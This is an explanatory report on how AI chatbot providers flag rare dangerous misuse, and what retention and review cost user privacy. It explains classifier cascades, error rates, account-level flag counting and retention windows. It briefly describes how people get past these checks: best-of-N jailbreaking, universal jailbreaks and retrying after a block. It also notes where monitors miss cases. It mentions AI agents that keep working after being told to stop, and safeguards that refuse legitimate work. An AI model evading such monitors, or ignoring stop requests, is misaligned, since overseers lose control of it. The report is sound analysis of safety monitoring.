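# User privacy and the detection of rare dangerous misuse of AI systems

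## What AI companies can see, and what they are looking for

Companies that offer AI chatbots, called providers here, receive everything their users type and usually keep it for a while. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude. Many users treat their conversations with chatbots as private. Almost all of these conversations are harmless, but a very small number may be part of an effort to prepare a shooting, develop a weapon or break into a computer network, and providers search for those few. Measures that protect privacy, such as deleting conversations quickly or stripping out names, remove some of the information that the search depends on. These measures differ in how much information they remove and in whether they give users the promised privacy.

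AI companies receive too many messages for people to read them all, so software has to do the first reading. OpenAI had passed 1 billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In early November, Adam Fry, who leads its consumer product, said it had 1.2 billion, up 200 million in two months, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. In mid-2025, more than 700 million weekly users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, or 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At the same rate per person, 1.2 billion users would send over 4 billion a day, though the two user counts may rest on different definitions. A person who spent ten seconds on each message could read 2,880 in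 an eight-hour day, so reading even the mid-2025 traffic would take roughly 870,000 people.

### One conversation, from screen to reviewer

Suppose a user named Daniel lost his job at a freight company in March. One evening he asks a chatbot to help him write a claim for unfair dismissal. He pastes in the dismissal letter and a spreadsheet of the company's delivery figures, and mentions that his doctor has just doubled his antidepressant. Around midnight he asks when night guards at a depot usually go off shift. He may be looking for a witness, or he may want to get into the building.

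Encryption protects Daniel's conversation as it travels across the internet, but the provider's servers normally decrypt his messages because the model works on readable text. The servers also hold any information that links the conversation to him, such as his email address and payment details.

The text also goes to a classifier, a model that scores a conversation for types of harm. The classifier processes all of Daniel's words but outputs only a few numbers, such as 0.02 for sexual content and 0.64, because of the guard, for violence. If a score passes the provider's limit, the system attaches a flag, an automated mark that the conversation or account may involve misuse. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI combines classifiers with reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files.

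AI companies also store prompts and outputs after the model has answered, which is called retention. Under the consumer rules in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a conversation that Daniel deletes disappears from his history immediately and from the company's back-end systems within 30 days. But if automated systems flag the conversation as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. If Daniel has agreed to let the company train models on his chats, it may also keep a copy without identifying details for up to five years.

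Some business customers have zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider discards prompts and outputs once it has processed a request. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has by default required at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models, with exceptions for some eligible customers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company's real-time classifiers still run on exempted customers' traffic, even though ZDR removes the log.

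A provider can make a log less revealing without deleting its contents. Pseudonymization replaces Daniel's identity with a code, such as "user 58213". The code still links all his conversations to each other, and anyone with the key can turn it back into his name. Anonymization alters the data with the aim that nobody can link it to him again. Deleting the code would not be enough here, because the dismissal letter names him and his employer. Using the letter to work out whose conversation it was is called re-identification.

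An analyst who studies how people use the system sees much less detail. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool of that name that Anthropic built for this purpose. A model writes a short description of each conversation, under instructions to leave out private details. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions into clusters, and a model gives each cluster a title and a summary. The system drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a final automated check removes any summary that still contains private information. The analyst's dashboard shows Daniel only as part of a count, next to a title like "Draft employment claims and workplace complaints". Reporting totals or shared features of a group in place of individual records is called aggregation. The question about the guard very probably doesn't appear, because it was one line in a long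 conversation about something else.

Human review normally begins with a flag, after which a person reads the content and decides what to do. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can by default read the conversations held under the company's 30-day rule. A small set of approved reviewers can get access, for instance after a flag, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. At OpenAI, trained staff assess a flagged conversation together with the conversations around it and the user's behavior over time. They may dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on. A limited subset of cases goes to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI also sends selected portions of content to outside service providers for data annotation and safety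 work, so the person reading may not be an employee. Whoever opens Daniel's case will read about the antidepressant and the delivery figures as well as the guard. These accounts of the review procedures come from the companies themselves.

### One person, or a campaign

Rare dangerous misuse means using an AI system in ways that are very infrequent but could contribute to death, mass harm or major damage. Examples include getting help to plan an attack on a crowd, make a pathogen more dangerous or shut down a hospital's computers. Most of what providers prohibit is much less serious. They remove people for spamming or reselling accounts, for example, but missing a few spammers would not be catastrophic.

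One person acting alone may mention the plan in only a few conversations, or in just one. If Daniel does mean harm, no other account resembles his, and the evidence is a few sentences. OpenAI keeps its criteria for going to the police flexible because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the means or the timing.

A misuse campaign spreads over many requests or accounts, and each request can pass for routine work. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt until one gets past the model's safeguards. Any single version is easy to overlook. The company says its classifiers can detect the pattern only by looking across many requests, and that the same is true of state-sponsored espionage and of data extortion, in which criminals steal files and demand money for them.

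Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to find a real, though much milder, case. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the usage policy, so a reviewer who read any one of them carefully would have found nothing wrong. Together, they exposed a spam network of automated accounts, which Anthropic then removed. Spam is not rare dangerous misuse, but the case shows that the evidence can lie entirely in the similarity between conversations.

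The number of people involved is a poor guide to which form of misuse a provider is facing. A single attacker with a script can leave the same traces as a campaign, and a lone person's intentions may become clear only over several weeks of chats. Detection depends on how much material someone must connect. A provider that deletes every conversation immediately can still catch a message that is alarming by itself, but it cannot count hundreds of variants sent over a week. Hiding small groups from analysts has nearly the opposite effect, because analysts can still see the spam network on the dashboard but not Daniel. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, and list this among its fundamental limitations.

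### Studying everyone and finding someone

Providers analyze conversations for two purposes that are easy to confuse. The first is to learn how people in general use a system. For example, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. The figure comes from a 0.1% sample of users, and a classifier sorted their messages into 53 categories to measure how many different things they did. Removing any one user from the sample would barely change the result, so a provider doing this kind of work can discard much of the information about individuals. OpenAI's wider series of usage reports does some of this by giving figures for regions within countries only "where privacy thresholds allow".

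The second purpose is to find one dangerous user. To stop an attack, the provider needs to know which account to look at, not just that a few users in every million discuss attacks. Choices that are sensible for the first purpose defeat the second. A 0.1% sample has a one in a thousand chance of including any given user, and OpenAI's study of habits after signing up also leaves out banned users, who are the people a safety team would have been looking for.

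Anthropic uses Clio for both research and safety investigations, with different settings. For research, Clio applies four layers of protection: the instruction to omit private details from conversation summaries, the same instruction for cluster summaries, the minimum cluster size and the final automated check. For safety investigations, Tamkin and colleagues report, Anthropic switches off the last two, and authorized staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic needs to identify accounts in order to act against anyone. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters, but it tested the version with all four layers, so it provides little evidence about what a safety analyst sees.

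In *Clio* (2024), the post that introduced the tool, Anthropic writes that "only the higher-level clusters are visible to human analysts". It later explains that its Trust and Safety team can use clusters to pick out individual accounts for review. Each statement is accurate for the use it describes, but a user who read only the first would misunderstand who might one day read their chats.

### What each side stands to lose

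In one evening, Daniel typed in a medical detail, the grounds for a possible lawsuit and figures that his former employer would call confidential. Such disclosures are common. Tamkin and colleagues put the sensitive personal and business information that users share first among the difficulties of studying usage data. Once a provider stores this information, thieves may steal it, a careless employee may expose it or a court may demand it. The longer the provider keeps it, the more time there is for any of these to happen. The people at risk include some who never used the system, like the manager named in Daniel's letter.

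Wrongful suspicion is a separate harm that can occur even if nothing leaks. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged people asking for résumé advice, programmers asking about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their characters' combat statistics. The résumés probably set off the classifiers because they are full of personal details, which also turn up when somebody is tracking a target. Such a mistake can persist long after the conversation ends, because an automated flag is enough to trigger Anthropic's two-year retention period, even if no person has confirmed it.

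People who suspect that a stranger may read their messages might not ask about a symptom, an abusive partner or a debt. Tamkin and colleagues list a loss of user trust among the risks of Clio, since some people may find such a system invasive whatever its safeguards. They raise this as a possibility but do not measure it, and the effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the questions people decide not to ask.

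The misuse that AI companies look for can cause harm that nobody can undo. OpenAI names mass shootings, bombing attempts and threats against public officials as the events it has in mind, and Anthropic puts additional safeguards on its most capable models, especially in biology and cybersecurity. The main argument for accepting some intrusion on a great many harmless users is that deaths are permanent, while a provider can lift a mistaken ban on appeal. This argument is serious, but it does not settle how much intrusion to accept, partly because privacy losses can be permanent too, as when a company leaks a diagnosis and cannot make people forget it.

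Two numbers describe how well a flagging system serves both sides. The detection rate is the share of dangerous cases that the system flags. If it flags 40 of 50 dangerous conversations, the rate is 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. If it flags 1,000 of a million harmless conversations, the rate is 0.1%, but even a rate that low produces many mistaken flags across billions of messages. Lowering the score needed for a flag tends to raise both rates. The system flags Daniel, whose score is 0.64, if the provider sets the limit at 0.6 but not at 0.7, and the same is true of every other user, harmless or dangerous, who scores between those limits.

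Providers can estimate the false-positive rate by having people check a sample of flags and a sample of ordinary traffic. The detection rate is much harder to estimate, because nobody has a list of the dangerous conversations that the system missed. Tamkin and colleagues asked a Claude model to rate conversations for concern on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared its average rating for each cluster with the share that the safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, but they diverged in some clusters, such as one of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, where the classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations. The comparison assumes that the model's ratings are correct, so a danger that both the model and the classifiers overlooked would count as agreement.

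## Flagging conversations when almost all are harmless

The most accurate ways of judging a conversation are too slow and expensive to use on billions of messages a day, so providers filter in stages. A cheap classifier scores every request, a stronger model examines whatever the classifier flags, and people read some of the conversations that are still flagged after that.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of the company's most capable models, describes a system that checks conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in stages. Fast classifiers first check only whether a message is about one of these subjects. Some of them use the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. If any classifier detects one of the subjects, the conversation goes to a "safety reasoner", a separate model that decides which category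 of threat, if any, the answer belongs to and blocks the answer if the risk is high. If the safety reasoner flags an account's conversations often enough, the account may get a deeper automated review, and in some cases a person reads the material.

Anthropic blocks dangerous answers in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe that uses very little compute reads Claude's activations on all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, and the whole system adds about 1% to the compute needed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind the system, reports that it uses 40 times less compute than the baseline classifier.

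### How many flags are correct

Suppose people have 500 million conversations with a chatbot in a day, which is what ChatGPT would have handled in mid-2025 if its conversations averaged five messages. Suppose also that ten of them are dangerous, and that the cheap classifier flags 99% of dangerous conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones. These numbers are illustrative. On average, the classifier flags 9.9 dangerous conversations and about 500,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 50,000 is correct.

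The general formula for the share of flags that are correct is

$$\text{share correct} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

where *p* is the share of conversations that are dangerous, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. Here *p* is one in 50 million, so false flags swamp the true ones unless *f* is about equally small. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could make only about ten mistakes in 500 million conversations. A better detection rate hardly matters to this share, since even perfect detection would add just one true flag every ten days.

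Suppose the stronger model rereads everything the classifier flagged and forwards 95% of the dangerous conversations and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then receive about 9 dangerous conversations a day and 500 harmless ones, so they still read mostly innocent people's chats. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for testing computer defenses, gives a compact way to calculate this using each stage's likelihood ratio, which is its detection rate divided by its false-positive rate. Each stage multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by its ratio. The ratios here are 990 for the classifier and 950 for the stronger model, which together raise the odds from 1 in 50 million to about 1 in 53.

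### When both stages make the same mistakes

The calculation treats the harmless conversations that reach the stronger model as a random sample, but the classifier picked them because they look dangerous. They might come from crime novelists, nurses asking about overdoses or people who test network security for a living. A harmless conversation that one model wrongly flags is more likely than average to be wrongly flagged by another, so if the stronger model wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary traffic, it will probably flag a larger share of these.

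*Agentic Security* represents the overlap as a number between 0 and 1 that sets how often the second stage repeats the first stage's mistakes. At 1, the second stage adds nothing. When the target is this rare, even a small overlap sends reviewers many more harmless conversations. If the stronger model repeats 1% of the classifier's false flags and judges the rest independently, reviewers receive about 5,500 harmless conversations a day instead of 500. If it repeats 10%, they receive about 50,000. The paper warns especially against building both stages from the same model with different prompts, because such stages tend to fail on the same inputs.

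Published figures suggest that, in practice, two checks can miss many of the same cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card (2026) gives separate detection rates for checks on the user's prompt and on the model's answer. In cybersecurity, the prompt check caught 74.9% of the dangerous test cases and the answer check caught 79.8%. If their misses were independent, only about 5% of cases would get past both. The overall detection rate was 80.6%, so 19.4% got past, nearly four times as many. For biology, the same calculation predicts that 1.3% would get past both, but 5.2% did. (This assumes that the overall rate counts a case as caught when either check catches it, which would explain why it is higher than both individual rates.) These checks run in parallel, but a second check run after the first would also add much less new information than its own detection rate suggests if both read the same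 conversation.

OpenAI tries to reduce shared mistakes by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers. Its first monitoring stage checks a conversation's topic, and its second checks whether the conversation is dangerous. This difference should also help, but the first stage still flags every legitimate question from a virologist, and only the second can clear it.

Another drawback of filtering in stages is that the stronger model never receives what the cheaper classifier rejects. When two stages err independently, their detection rates multiply, which is why 99% and 95% gave only 94% above. *Cascade Detector Analysis and Application to Biomedical Microscopy* (2025) proves this for a system that scans images first at low resolution and then at high resolution. A weak first stage can lead to far more misses. *WebOverlay* (2026) reports an experiment on 2,364 web pages in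 which a cheaper model screened for overlays, such as pop-ups, before a better model was used. At the setting that halved the better model's workload, the cheaper model discarded about a third of the real overlays. The paper recommends running the better model on everything if missing an overlay matters, but that may be too expensive for a provider with billions of messages.

### Whose conversations people read

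In the example, reviewers read about 53 harmless conversations for each dangerous one. If there were 1,000 dangerous conversations a day instead of ten, the same system would send them 940 dangerous and 500 harmless ones, so most of what they read would be dangerous. If there were only one a day, they would read about 530 harmless conversations for each dangerous one. In all three cases the system exposes 500 innocent people a day, but the benefit that might justify exposing them shrinks as dangerous conversations become rarer.

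The stronger model therefore protects privacy as well as saving labor. Without it, people would have to read all 500,000 false flags or ignore most of them. Reading them all, at five minutes a conversation, would take about 5,200 full-time reviewers, compared with five for the 500 that remain with the model. OpenAI's public account of its review process gives no figures for how many cases a reviewer handles or how often reviewers are wrong, so any estimate for human review rests on assumptions.

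The formula also applies to reviewers, who act as another classifier. If they recognize 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly confirm 2% of the harmless ones, they confirm about eight dangerous cases and ten harmless ones a day. More than half of the people they judge dangerous would be innocent, which is especially serious if the next step is a call to the police. Reviewers can be more accurate if they read more of a user's conversations, as OpenAI's do. But if a reviewer opens ten conversations to resolve each flag, 500 false flags a day expose 5,000 conversations.

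Some users face more of this exposure than others. Somebody who only asks for recipes will almost never trigger a flag, while a security researcher might do so every week. OpenAI told users in *Path to Astra* (2026) to expect its safeguards to slow, pause or stop some legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and some tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that their classifiers for chemical weapons raised false positives more noticeably on questions about chemistry.

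### Where to set the cutoff

If a provider requires a higher score for a flag, it flags fewer innocent users but misses more dangerous ones. Suppose a stricter cutoff lowers the cheap classifier's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% and its detection rate from 99% to 70%. The classifier then flags 450,000 fewer harmless conversations a day and misses about three more dangerous ones, or roughly 1,000 more a year.

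At the looser cutoff, the classifier flags about 50,000 harmless conversations for each dangerous one, but this average understates the effect of loosening the cutoff. Moving from the strict cutoff to the loose one flags about 155,000 more harmless conversations for each additional dangerous one. After the stronger model filters these, a reviewer sees about 160 harmless conversations for each extra dangerous one. A provider weighing privacy against safety should look at this marginal ratio, because the classifier catches the easy cases first and each further loosening usually finds fewer dangerous conversations per harmless one flagged.

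Sharma and colleagues built extremely strict classifiers to stop Claude from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An estimated 183 active participants then spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all dangerous questions. None of them got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. No company could offer customers a system that refuses so much, let alone send that much traffic to human reviewers.

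An improved version for the same subjects lowered the false-positive rate to about 1.74% and blocked more of a sample of the participants' attacks. Sharma and colleagues had changed the cutoffs and also trained the classifiers on many more examples of harmless content. They found that larger classifiers and more training data generally caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate. A better classifier can therefore catch more attacks while flagging fewer harmless conversations, whereas moving a classifier's cutoff reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

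For a later set of classifiers, Sharma and colleagues capped the false-positive rates, then chose the cutoffs that caught the most attacks within the caps. One cap allowed the system to refuse up to an additional 0.5% of the harmless conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In the example, 0.5% would be 2.5 million conversations a day. That rate may be tolerable for refusals, since the user can rephrase the question or give up, but it would be far too high for human review, where each mistake means that a stranger reads a harmless conversation.

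### What companies have measured

Published test results now exist for several companies' safeguards, but most of the tests measure blocking rather than the flags that reach a reviewer. Dataconomy's *OpenAI voegt dreigingsfilter toe aan zijn slimste modellen* (April 2025) reported that OpenAI had added a monitor for biological risks to its models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's testers had spent about 1,000 hours marking unsafe conversations to help develop it. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-6 Astra's safeguards refused harmful biology requests and allowed harmless ones.

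| Safeguard | Dangerous cases caught | Harmless cases refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology monitor for o3 and o4-mini, 2025 | 98.7% in a simulated test | Not given | Dataconomy |
| Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers, 2025 | 95% of 5,681 new jailbreak attempts | 0.38 percentage points more than without them | Sharma and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 monitor, biology, 2026 | 94.8% | Not given | OpenAI |
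| GPT-5.6 monitor, cybersecurity, 2026 | 80.6% | Not given | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra safeguards, biology, 2026 | 82.9% | 4.7% | OpenAI |

The systems cannot be ranked from these rows, because each test used different cases and some tests were deliberately hard. The biggest problem is the missing false-positive rates. A monitor that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, so we can learn little from 94.8% alone about how many innocent users the monitor flags. SecureBio's test is more informative because it measured refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 66.2% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, so Astra's safeguards caught a quarter more of the harmful requests while refusing nearly five times as many harmless ones. The two models differ in more than their cutoffs, but some of that improvement came with more refusals for users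 with honest questions about biology.

The lowest rate on live traffic comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which reports that the two-stage system refused 0.05% of production traffic. That is impressive for a system that blocks answers, but it would still mean 250,000 refusals a day in the example. Human reviewers who opened all of those conversations would find nearly every one harmless.

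Even false-positive rates, the easier of the two error rates to measure, are uncertain when they are this small. The 0.38-point increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's post announcing the results, *Constitutional Classifiers*, notes that it was not statistically significant. Even if the classifiers had refused none of the 5,000, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.06%, or 300,000 conversations a day in the example. To show that two stages together wrongly flag fewer than one harmless conversation in a million, a company would need to test them on about three million harmless conversations without a single mistake.

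### The cases nobody finds

Missed cases are much harder to count. In the example, a random sample of a million conversations has a 2% chance of containing any dangerous ones. To measure a detection rate of around 95% to within five percentage points, a provider would need about 73 dangerous conversations. To find that many by random sampling, it would have to read about 3.7 billion conversations, more than a week of all users' conversations, which would destroy the privacy the system is supposed to protect.

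Sampling works for more common problems. For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took conversations without identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and labeled the results with software. It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's answers would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 470 violations per million. The same method would be very unlikely to detect a problem 20,000 times rarer.

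Companies therefore choose the cases in their test sets deliberately. For the GPT-5.6 monitor, OpenAI combined borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators had found, and synthetic examples of behavior it had not seen in real use. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the cases. This approach is sensible, but the real cases are ones somebody had already found, and the synthetic ones are limited to what the designers could imagine. If both the monitor and the investigators miss a new method of attack, it never enters the test, and the measured detection rate stays high.

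Test sets also tend to leave out how attackers respond to being blocked. OpenAI acknowledged that the 98.7% figure did not account for people who try again with a new prompt. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 48% chance of getting through at least once. Attempts are not independent, though, because an attacker can reuse a method that works. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers could see more of the safeguards than real attackers can, and OpenAI worked to fix the methods they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. A monitor that catches 80.6% of a fixed set of cases may catch almost none of the conversations in which an attacker uses such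 a method.

### Counting flags by account

Those 50 attempts would also leave about 49 blocked requests on the attacker's account. OpenAI's threat model for biology relies on this. The company expects that someone making a weapon would need repeated help with many steps, so it worries more about persistent attempts than about one dangerous answer slipping through. OpenAI has said that it concentrates on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*) and that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024.

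Waiting for several flags before reviewing a user's conversations also spares many innocent users from review. If someone has 100 harmless conversations in a month, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one flag is almost 10%. The chance of three or more is only about 0.015% if the mistakes are independent.

Penetration testers and thriller writers are likely to be wrongly flagged repeatedly, because their ordinary work resembles misuse every day. Requiring three flags before review removes the accidental cases, so people like these make up a larger share of the cases reviewers see. Partly for this reason, OpenAI lets vetted security and biology researchers apply for special access, though they have to prove who they are.

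Such a rule would also miss Daniel, if he does mean harm, because his only warning sign was a single question. For violence, OpenAI starts human review from a flagged account or conversation and has published no minimum number of flags. This means more false alarms, but it is meant to catch people like him. A provider that does count flags has to know which ones came from the same account and keep the earlier ones long enough to add them up.

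## Keeping conversations long enough to connect them

How long a provider has to keep its records depends on how widely the evidence is spread. A provider can catch a request for working instructions to make a nerve agent without storing anything, because the request is alarming by itself. A classifier that reads a single request may also be reading several hours of work, because the model keeps no record between requests and chat software normally resends the whole conversation with each new message. But the classifier has no access to the user's other conversations.

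Some projects look suspicious only when someone compares several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave to reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question on its own could come from a system administrator. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives further examples, including people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, groups that coordinate across accounts, and AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that keep going after the user tells them to stop.

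Past records can also help a provider detect stolen credentials. Business customers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests, and they identify themselves with a secret key. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, who took an AI key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A political hacking campaign in Europe ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. All of these requests appeared to come from legitimate customers. To notice that a customer's traffic has changed, a provider needs some record of that customer's earlier traffic.

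### Ten weak signals in a month

Suppose a classifier gives each conversation up to 100 points for signs of a planned intrusion, and the provider reviews an account once its total reaches 80. Over a month, a user has ten conversations worth 10 points each, one every three days. If the provider deletes everything after a day, the account never has more than 10 points. If it keeps a 30-day total, the account reaches 80 points on day 22, with the eighth conversation.

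Harmless users collect points too. Suppose there are 100 million of them, and each has one of these 10-point conversations a month on average, at random times. The number in a given window then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent random events. The chance that a harmless user has at least eight is

$$P(\text{at least } 8) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{7} \frac{e^{-m}\,m^{i}}{i!}$$

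where *m* is the average number per user in the window, which is 1 for 30 days and 3 for 90 days.

| Window | Most points from the ten conversations | Harmless accounts that reach 80 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | Practically none |
| 7 days | 30 | Practically none |
| 30 days | 100 | About 1,000 |
| 90 days | 100 | About 1.2 million |

Tripling the window from 30 to 90 days multiplies the number of innocent people flagged by more than 1,000. The provider could raise the cutoff to compensate, but to no more than 100 points if it still wants to catch the ten conversations. At that cutoff, the 30-day window flags about 11 harmless accounts and the 90-day window flags about 110,000. The suspicious conversations took 28 days, so the other two months only give innocent people more time to collect points. A longer window is worthwhile only for detecting projects that last that long.

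Real users also differ much more than the formula assumes. Suppose 100,000 of the harmless users work in computer security and, like the intruder, have ten such conversations a month. With a 30-day window and a cutoff of 80 points, about 78,000 of them would come up for review, compared with the 1,000 users who came up by chance. With a one-day window, almost none of them would.

Adding up points requires only an account code, a date and a score, so a provider could keep those and delete the text, which would protect users much better than keeping a full log. But the intruder and the security tester get the same scores, and somebody has to read the conversations to learn whether all ten are about one company that never asked for a test. Without the text, the provider also cannot recalculate old scores if it later finds that its classifier was faulty or learns of a new kind of attack.

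### What the stored record exposes

A provider that handles 500 million conversations a day and keeps them all for 30 days holds 15 billion at any time, so a thief who copied them all would get 30 times as much as from a one-day store. If a user mentions their health on one day in ten, a one-day store has a 10% chance of containing a mention of it, and a 30-day store has a 96% chance. A longer record also makes it easier to combine details about a person. Daniel revealed a good deal about himself on the night he asked about the guards, and a month of his chats might add where he applied for work and how he was sleeping.

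People with legal authority can demand stored conversations for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic processes requests from governments and law enforcement agencies, and these requests can cover the content of conversations. People who are allowed to use the records may also abuse them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* mentions that Flock Safety, a surveillance company, cut its retention period to seven days in August 2026 after dozens of cases of abuse by police.

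The best-known demand for chatbot logs came from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, arguing among other things that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around its paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them, including chats from a vast number of people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

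OpenAI's duty to keep new data under the order ended on September 26, 2025, but it kept what it had already saved. In November the judge told OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. Nobody had collected these conversations for a lawsuit about newspaper articles. A retention period is therefore only a default, which a court can extend after users have typed their messages.

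The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their conversations. Even a sincere promise to delete data later protects users less than not storing it.

### How long providers keep conversations

For business traffic, 30 days is a common default at both Anthropic and OpenAI, with exceptions in both directions.

| Service | Default period | What can change it |
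|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | After a flag, up to two years for text and seven for scores; up to five years for training data, if the user agrees |
| Anthropic's most capable models, business customers | At least 30 days | Longer for a safety investigation or legal duty; temporary ZDR for some customers |
| Other Claude models, business customers | Set by the customer's agreement, which may include ZDR | The terms of that agreement |
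| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs the data to prevent harm |
| OpenAI API with ZDR | No prompts or outputs in monitoring logs | Exceptions for some images, features and customers |

ZDR has never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans, according to The Next Web. Google's consumer service kept conversations longer than either company's ordinary 30 days. In 2025 it kept Gemini app conversations for 18 months by default, and for up to three years if a human reviewer had seen them.

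ZDR has exceptions. If an OpenAI classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, the company keeps the image for a person to check. Features that require storage, such as one that saves a conversation until the customer deletes it, are not eligible for ZDR. OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a customer for specific models, with written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store and read the content that its classifiers flag.

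OpenAI also makes ZDR customers responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. A customer such as a bank may be well placed to do this, since it can keep its own logs and knows its employees. But a small company that has built a chatbot for the public may have neither the staff nor the expertise to recognize an attack.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one very capable model. Fable is for general use, and Mythos, which has some safeguards removed, is for approved partners. Anthropic also announced that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, even when customers reached them through another company's cloud service. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their chats. Businesses with ZDR had to give it up to use the new models. *How Fable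 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), by the technology advisory firm Forrester, warned clients that the rule overrode their existing zero-retention agreements and that they could not opt out.

Anthropic said it would use the data to defend against new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to find and reduce false positives. Reducing false positives could benefit users directly. Anthropic had deliberately made Fable's safeguards overcautious, although they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A company that keeps no conversations has trouble finding out which interventions were mistakes. Anthropic also promised not to train models on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety.

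A technical white paper accompanied the announcement and covered the threats to the stored data and the controls that protect it. According to Forrester, the paper also explains when Anthropic keeps data for more than 30 days. Anthropic has changed its public wording on this point. The June 9 text, which the user lebovic shared in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, made an exception for data that was "part of a safety investigation" or that the law required Anthropic to keep. Anthropic now describes the first exception as data that its automated systems have flagged, although its list of covered models still refers to an investigation. The difference could matter a great deal, because software can flag a harmless conversation that nobody investigates. Anthropic calls these cases rare but gives no number.

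The security chiefs of two customers, the data company Databricks and the payments company Stripe, endorsed the rule on the day it took effect. But Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models, as *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms said they could not adopt the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions.

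Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains some of the practical objections to keeping conversations. A business that lets a new company hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and rewrite contracts. Rules also limit who may see privileged legal documents or reports on the safety of drugs. In these cases even a perfectly secure log at Anthropic could be a problem, because the customer has promised that no outsider will have the information.

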